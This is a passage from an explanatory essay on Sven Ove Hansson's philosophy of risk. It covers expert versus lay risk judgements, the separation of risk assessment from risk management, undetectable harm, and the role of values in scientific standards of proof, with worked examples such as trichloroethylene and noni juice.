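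The survey also has the problem that Rowe and Wright described. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the median ages were 36.5 for the experts and 51 for the public. The experts were not always less worried than the public. They gave higher risk ratings to an AI that knows everything about them and to one that divides society.

### Plain mistakes

Some lay judgements are wrong. In studies that Slovic and his colleagues describe in *Facts vs. Fears*, students and members of the League of Women Voters judged how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. They thought that accidents killed as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought that homicides were about as frequent as deaths from stroke, which were about 11 times as common. Unusual values don't explain these errors, because the questions were about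 numbers.

News coverage may have misled them. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, but two newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. People's errors closely matched this coverage, though Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also follow their readers' interests.

Hansson writes that on "some (but not all)" occasions when experts complain about an irrational public, the real difference is that the public has focused on uncertainties and the experts on their estimates. On the other occasions, the experts' complaint may be justified. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson 2004) lists ten fallacies common in public debates, including a "fallacy of naturalness" as well as a "technocratic fallacy" and an "infallibility fallacy".

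In practice, it is hard to tell whether people who disagree with experts about a risk are mistaken or have a different concern. One test is to give them the correct figure and see whether they change their minds. Experts have in effect tried this on a large scale. Merkelsen (2011), in *The expert-lay controversy in risk research and management*, recounts that they first tried to close the gap between expert and lay views by informing the public, who were surprisingly unwilling to be educated. Later attempts at dialogue also achieved far less than predicted. As Merkelsen recognises, this may mean that ignorance never caused the gap, or just that the experts communicated badly.

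### What Hansson leaves to experts

Hansson thinks experts should investigate facts and options but not make the decision themselves. Nor should they reduce the facts to a single dimension that leaves the decision-maker no choice. In the gas-leak case, an engineer would report the 0.9 and the 0.001, explain how reliable they are, and look for other options, such as evacuating the neighbours first.

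He gives several reasons for leaving the decision itself to politics. Analysts can count deaths and economic losses, but it is virtually impossible to quantify the risk of social isolation or of increased tensions between social classes. Controversial decisions also tend to require bargaining and compromise, which are not part of a risk analyst's work. Van de Poel (2025) points out that decisions about acceptable risk involve moral uncertainty as well as uncertainty about facts. Decision-makers may not know, for instance, whether to aim for the greatest good for the greatest number.

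Hansson is less convincing when he attacks what he calls the "technocratic dream", in which analysts calculate risks the same way for every part of society and direct money to wherever it reduces total risk most. He objects that mammography, railway safety and workplace safety are each tied to other issues, such as the organisation of preventive medicine or labour law. This is true, but if a government could save ten lives on the roads for the price of saving one in a factory, voters would surely want to know, and they could find out only through a common measure. Hansson could accept the calculation as one of the facts that experts provide, as long as it does not settle the matter.

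Politicians make mistakes too, and they need expert advice. In *Asymmetry, disagreement and biases*, a study of the advisory commissions that Nordic governments use, Holst and Molander conclude that worries about the power of experts point to real problems, but that critics should not overstate these problems and governments can address them through the design of expert bodies. Hansson similarly regards a wide gap between experts and the public as a failure in society's division of intellectual labour, for which either side may be responsible. In the case of the micro-organism, a government could pay a second group of biologists to look for errors in the first group's report before anyone votes on it.

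## Can the science of risk be kept apart from policy?

In 1983, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave what became the official answer to this question by dividing work on risk into two stages. In risk assessment, scientists identify dangers and estimate how large they are. In risk management, officials decide what to do about them. This division was meant to confine values to risk management. If a factory wants to use a new solvent, toxicologists estimate how many workers it will make ill, and a regulator then weighs those illnesses against the solvent's benefits.

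Hansson thinks that attempts like this to separate facts from values have helped. Early risk analysts often presented judgments that a risk was acceptable as scientific findings, and people are now much more aware of the values in risk assessments. But he still finds hidden values. For example, the best estimates he knew of put the cancer risk from a given dose of radiation about 40% higher for women than for men, yet the recommended exposure limits are based on a population average. An assessor who uses the average has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much protection women will get.

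### From data to policy

Hansson uses a simple model of how scientific data influence decisions. Scientists critically assess experimental results and other observations, and the statements that pass enter what he calls the scientific corpus. Roughly, the corpus consists of whatever a sufficiently detailed textbook could state without reservation for the time being. Anyone who wants to add a statement to it has the burden of proof. Policymakers can then take information from the corpus, and for many purposes this is the only sensible thing to do. For example, an engineer designing a bridge looks up the strength of steel instead of reassessing the evidence for it.

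The strict entry requirements protect more against false positives, or type I errors, than against false negatives, or type II errors. A false positive means accepting an effect that does not exist, and a false negative means missing one that does. Scientists generally consider false positives worse because other researchers may build on them, while a false negative just leaves a question open. The usual tests of statistical significance limit false positives but do not protect against false negatives.

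In practical decisions, the priority may be the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. If the airline wrongly treats a sound engine as defective, the passengers are late. If it wrongly treats a defective engine as sound, they may die. Suppose that a delay costs €100,000 and that a crash, with the lost lives somehow expressed in money, costs €1 billion. On a plain expectation-value calculation, the airline should delay the flight if the probability of a crash is greater than

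100,000/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000.

Such weak evidence that an engine is defective is enough to keep the plane on the ground, although no journal would publish the claim.

Chemicals raise the same problem. Suppose the first tests of a substance show some signs that it is dangerous, but no proof. The danger does not enter the corpus, so a regulator who relied on the corpus alone would not act on it. Hansson therefore adds a direct route from data to policy, where practical needs determine how much evidence is enough. Regulators can then restrict the substance while toxicologists still regard the question as open.

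Critics call the precautionary principle unscientific because it allows governments to act against unproven threats. In his talk on the myths of risk, Hansson replied that "unscientific" has two meanings. Creationism is unscientific because it contradicts science, while a judgement that a painting is beautiful is unscientific only in the sense that it is not based on science. The precautionary principle is unscientific only in the second sense, and so is the rule that regulators should wait for full proof, because no experiment could determine how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

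Hansson even argues that precaution requires more science than waiting for proof. A cautious regulator gives the same kinds of evidence the same relative weights as any other regulator, but acts on less evidence. Many chemicals may show inconclusive signs of danger. A regulator who acts only on proof can ignore these signs, while a cautious one needs scientists who can consistently tell the serious signs from the trivial ones.

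This is a good answer to the critics, but the direct route still depends partly on the corpus. Toxicologists interpret inconclusive data using biochemistry, which scientists built up under the ordinary standards of proof. If the main aim were to avoid missing any poison, toxicologists would also have to take seriously metabolic pathways that lack sufficient evidence, and then reconsider the chemistry behind them. Hansson recognises this problem. An ideal Bayesian reasoner might reassess everything, but each human scientist has access to only a small part of the corpus, which rests on innumerable earlier decisions about what to accept. Scientists can adjust their standards in some places, but they cannot rebuild the whole corpus for each purpose. So even a cautious assessment probably inherits some of ordinary science's tendency to miss real effects.

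### Harm that nobody can detect

Some harm doesn't show up in the statistics. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes five extra cases of cancer among the 1,000 people exposed to it.

| Disease | Expected cases without the chemical | Expected cases with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatic angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer | about 0 | 5 |
| Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

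Almost nobody gets hepatic angiosarcoma without exposure to the chemical, so doctors can identify the five victims. They cannot tell which five of the fifteen leukaemia patients the chemical made ill, but Hansson says the increase is clearly distinguishable from random variation. The increase in lung cancer is not, because when 100 cases are expected, 105 or more will occur by chance about 32% of the time.

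Hansson's leukaemia figures do not quite support him. When 10 cases are expected among 1,000 people, 15 or more will occur by chance about 8% of the time, which fails the usual 5% test. Passing it takes at least 16 cases. Because the chemical leads to 15 on average, more than half of such studies would miss its effect, so the figures are a better example of a false negative. With 2,000 people, 30 cases where 20 are expected would pass easily, since chance alone produces that many only about 2% of the time. The distinction between leukaemia and lung cancer therefore holds, but showing it takes a larger group.

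In principle, studying a large enough group would reveal the extra lung cancers too, but a slight difference in smoking habits between exposed and unexposed people could produce an increase of the same size. Hansson says that, as a rule of thumb, epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase only if it is at least about 10% of the normal rate. The 5% rise in lung cancer is below that threshold, while the 50% rise in leukaemia is well above it.

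The lifetime risk of dying from one of the more common fatal diseases, such as coronary disease, is around 10%. An increase of a tenth of that is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.

A chemical might therefore kill one in every hundred people exposed to it without epidemiologists being able to tell. Yet the most commonly proposed thresholds below which a lethal risk need not concern us are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and Hansson found it difficult to find proposals above 1 in 10,000. He calls the difference between the risks that scientists can detect and those that people commonly accept the "ethical gap". It is a factor of 100 to 10,000.

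The gap is narrower for rare diseases, as a few cases of angiosarcoma would stand out even in a much larger population. The gap isn't evidence that any particular chemical is harmful, but it is a strong objection to treating undetectable harm as no harm. Hansson calls the Health Physics Society's 1996 position on low radiation doses untenable. The society, an American association of radiation specialists, stated that nobody should estimate the risk to people whose exposure above the natural background was below 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime, and that the most likely outcome was zero health effects.

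Hansson suggests combining two ways to bridge the gap between the risks scientists can detect and the smaller risks that concern regulators. First, scientists can study how a substance works in the body, which could reveal effects too small to measure. Similarly, we know from physics that pouring some hot water into a lake warms it, even though we cannot measure the change. Second, regulators can use safety factors, which set the permitted dose at a fraction of the dose studied. If regulators accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 and scientists can detect only 1 in 100, a safety factor of 1,000 would cover the difference exactly only if the risk falls in proportion to the dose. To find out whether it does, scientists need to know how the substance works.

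### Value judgements that only experts can make

Safety factors do not fit neatly into the 1983 division, because choosing one takes both toxicology and a view about how safe people should be. Hansson and Aven (2014), in *Is Risk Analysis Scientific?*, proposed a model that has room for such choices. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, describes its five stages:

1. Evidence: experts gather data through testing and analysis.
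2. Knowledge base: the data contribute to what the experts in the field take as given.
3. Broad risk evaluation: experts reach a summary judgement of the risks and uncertainties in the case at hand.
4. Decision-maker's review: the decision-maker combines this judgement with other information and concerns.
5. Decision.

Experts also carry out the broad risk evaluation, where values other than scientific ones, such as the importance of health, are supposed to enter. In the 1983 division, by contrast, experts deal with facts and officials add the values. In Aven's example, engineers have tested a product extensively but cannot exclude a rare failure 25 years later. Deciding to disregard that possibility is far from value-free, but laypeople cannot make the decision in practice because it requires a deep understanding of the evidence. Scientific committees regularly work in this "no man's land"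 between science and policy, and people often criticise them for their values.

Hansson thus keeps the line between science and policy but moves it. Whether anyone has proved that a chemical causes cancer is still a scientific question, but deciding if the evidence is strong enough to restrict the chemical is a practical one, even if a scientist has to help answer it.

Experts can evaluate the same chemical very differently. Rudén (2001), in *The Use and Evaluation of Primary Data*, compared 29 cancer risk assessments of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. She found that the assessors had used surprisingly incomplete data and that biased selection may have influenced some of their conclusions. They also often interpreted the same study differently. A companion paper, *Interpretations of primary carcinogenicity data in 29 trichloroethylene risk assessments* (2001), discusses two of the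 reasons. The assessors judged the statistics differently, and they disagreed about whether results from animal tests were toxicologically relevant.

These disagreements need not involve values. An assessor may overlook a study through carelessness, and whether a tumour in a mouse is relevant to humans is a question of fact. But when the evidence is inconclusive, someone who mainly fears missing a carcinogen may count a doubtful tumour that someone who mainly fears a false alarm would dismiss. According to *Trichloroethylene*, by Lash, Kromhout and colleagues, a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 2012 that trichloroethylene causes cancer in humans. That conclusion does not show which of the 29 assessors had read the earlier evidence correctly, because the working group could also use later studies.

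### Can scientists leave practical values out?

Even the corpus may depend on value judgements. In a well-known argument from 1953, the American philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make such judgements as scientists. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

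Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Some use the wider term "epistemic risk" to include the risks scientists take when they choose a method or interpret data, as the trichloroethylene assessors did. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, holds that social values are part of the ideal of good scientific reasoning, not just of actual practice. In her view, values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot themselves count as evidence.

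The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities for others to act on, without accepting or rejecting hypotheses themselves. Hansson cannot use this answer, because he thinks that people cannot cope without treating some things as certain. His revolver example even supports Rudner, since what he is willing to treat as certain there depends on the stakes. In his 2004 paper, Hansson concludes that the theory of knowledge cannot be independent of moral and other practical values. Yet he writes in the same paper that science "programmatically ignores considerations of practical value".

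These claims seem inconsistent, because Hansson regards the corpus as the result of reducing uncertainty to provisional belief. He replies that people with limited mental capacities need a common store of beliefs to use for most purposes. If every scientist set the standard of proof according to the consequences they personally feared, nobody could rely on a textbook without knowing its author's fears. So there are practical reasons for a rule that keeps practical values out of individual decisions about what to accept, just as the public may benefit from judges who ignore public opinion.

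The defence explains why scientists should share a standard, but not how strict it should be. A general standard may also be too lenient for a particular use, as Rudner's drug example suggests.

According to Stamenkovic (2023), in *Remarks on Hansson's model of value-dependent scientific corpus*, Hansson still wanted to exclude practical values from the corpus in 2007, but since 2014 he has let them raise the standard of proof for a statement, though never lower it. On this view, scientists should consider the most demanding use anyone might make of the statement and require enough evidence for that. If less evidence is enough for some other purpose, people can act on the statement without adding it to the corpus. For example, doctors may treat the evidence for an antiviral drug as sufficient against one infection but not another, depending on how serious the infection is, without changing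 their view of whether scientists have shown that the drug works.

This model incorporates about half of Rudner's argument. The possible consequences of a mistake can lead scientists to require stronger evidence, but the urgency of a problem cannot justify treating a suspicion as an established fact. Stamenkovic considers the model a very good candidate for managing the influence of values, partly because it is simple and protects the reliability of science. He also warns that scientists may not be able to foresee the most demanding use of a statement, that a standard strict enough for that use will be too strict for others, and that preferring false negatives to false positives may do harm.

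Companies might also exploit the revised model. A manufacturer could argue that scientists should demand exceptionally strong proof before declaring its product carcinogenic, because a mistaken finding would cost it billions. Hansson can reply that regulators may still restrict the product on weaker evidence. But the manufacturer could then truthfully tell courts and customers that the danger was scientifically unproven.

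### Separate institutions

Values can influence science before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?*, Vareman and Persson (2010) grant that there are good motives for the separation, since citizens want risk management to serve society's goals and do not want political views to influence the assessment of facts. But when Vareman and Persson compared an example of good science with a risk assessment, they concluded that both involve values from outside science.

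Vareman and Persson (2005) used the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna in the 1840s, in an earlier Swedish chapter, *Kan riskbedömare och riskhanterare leva åtskilda?* ("Can Risk Assessors and Risk Managers Live Apart?"). Childbed fever was killing 7–11% of the women in one maternity ward of his hospital and about 2% in another. Medical students trained in the deadlier ward and midwives in the safer one. To test whether the students' careless examinations were to blame, Semmelweis could have swapped the staff, but that would have endangered the women in the safer ward. Stopping the students' training altogether was politically impossible, so he cut down their examinations instead.

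Semmelweis's case is consistent with Hansson's model. His scruples limited the evidence he could collect, but they did not affect what that evidence supported. The model covers only whether scientists should accept a statement, and few philosophers object to ethical limits on experiments.

Vareman and Persson's example of a risk assessment concerns noni juice, a fruit drink that a company wanted to sell in the European Union. In the most sensitive toxicity test, ten rats drank the most concentrated juice for 13 weeks, the equivalent of 80 ml per kilogram of body weight a day, and showed no ill effects. (Even if the juice harmed one rat in ten, there would be about a 35% chance that all ten stayed healthy.) The Belgian authorities divided this dose by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and humans and another ten for differences among humans. The EU's scientific committee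 held that assessors should not apply a safety factor to a whole food. For a person weighing 60 kg, the daily limits were

80 × 60 = 4,800 ml in the EU's assessment, and

80/100 × 60 = 48 ml in the Belgian one.

The committee estimated that people would drink between 30 and 133 ml a day. The higher figure is less than 3% of the EU limit but almost three times the Belgian limit. The two sides could agree on what happened to the rats and still disagree about whether to allow the juice. In Hansson and Aven's model, the choice of a safety factor belongs to the broad risk evaluation, so Hansson can agree with Vareman and Persson that this part of the assessment involves values.

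They consider whether politicians could set general rules for assessments without interfering in individual cases. A rule that assessors must always use a safety factor of at least 100 for food would be acceptable, but an order to double the factor for noni juice alone would not. Such rules have an international precedent. In 2007, the members of Codex, which sets food standards, adopted principles that commit policymakers to establishing a "risk assessment policy" before assessments begin, with input from a broad range of people (Hartley 2014).

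Even with general rules, policymakers can influence individual assessments, because they decide what to ask. If they ask only whether noni juice is safe to drink, the assessors will not investigate how it affects the environment when poured down the drain. Vareman and Persson think society should decide which risks are relevant, so they do not want assessors to choose the questions. They trust openness about the whole process more than they trust the separation of assessors and managers into different institutions.
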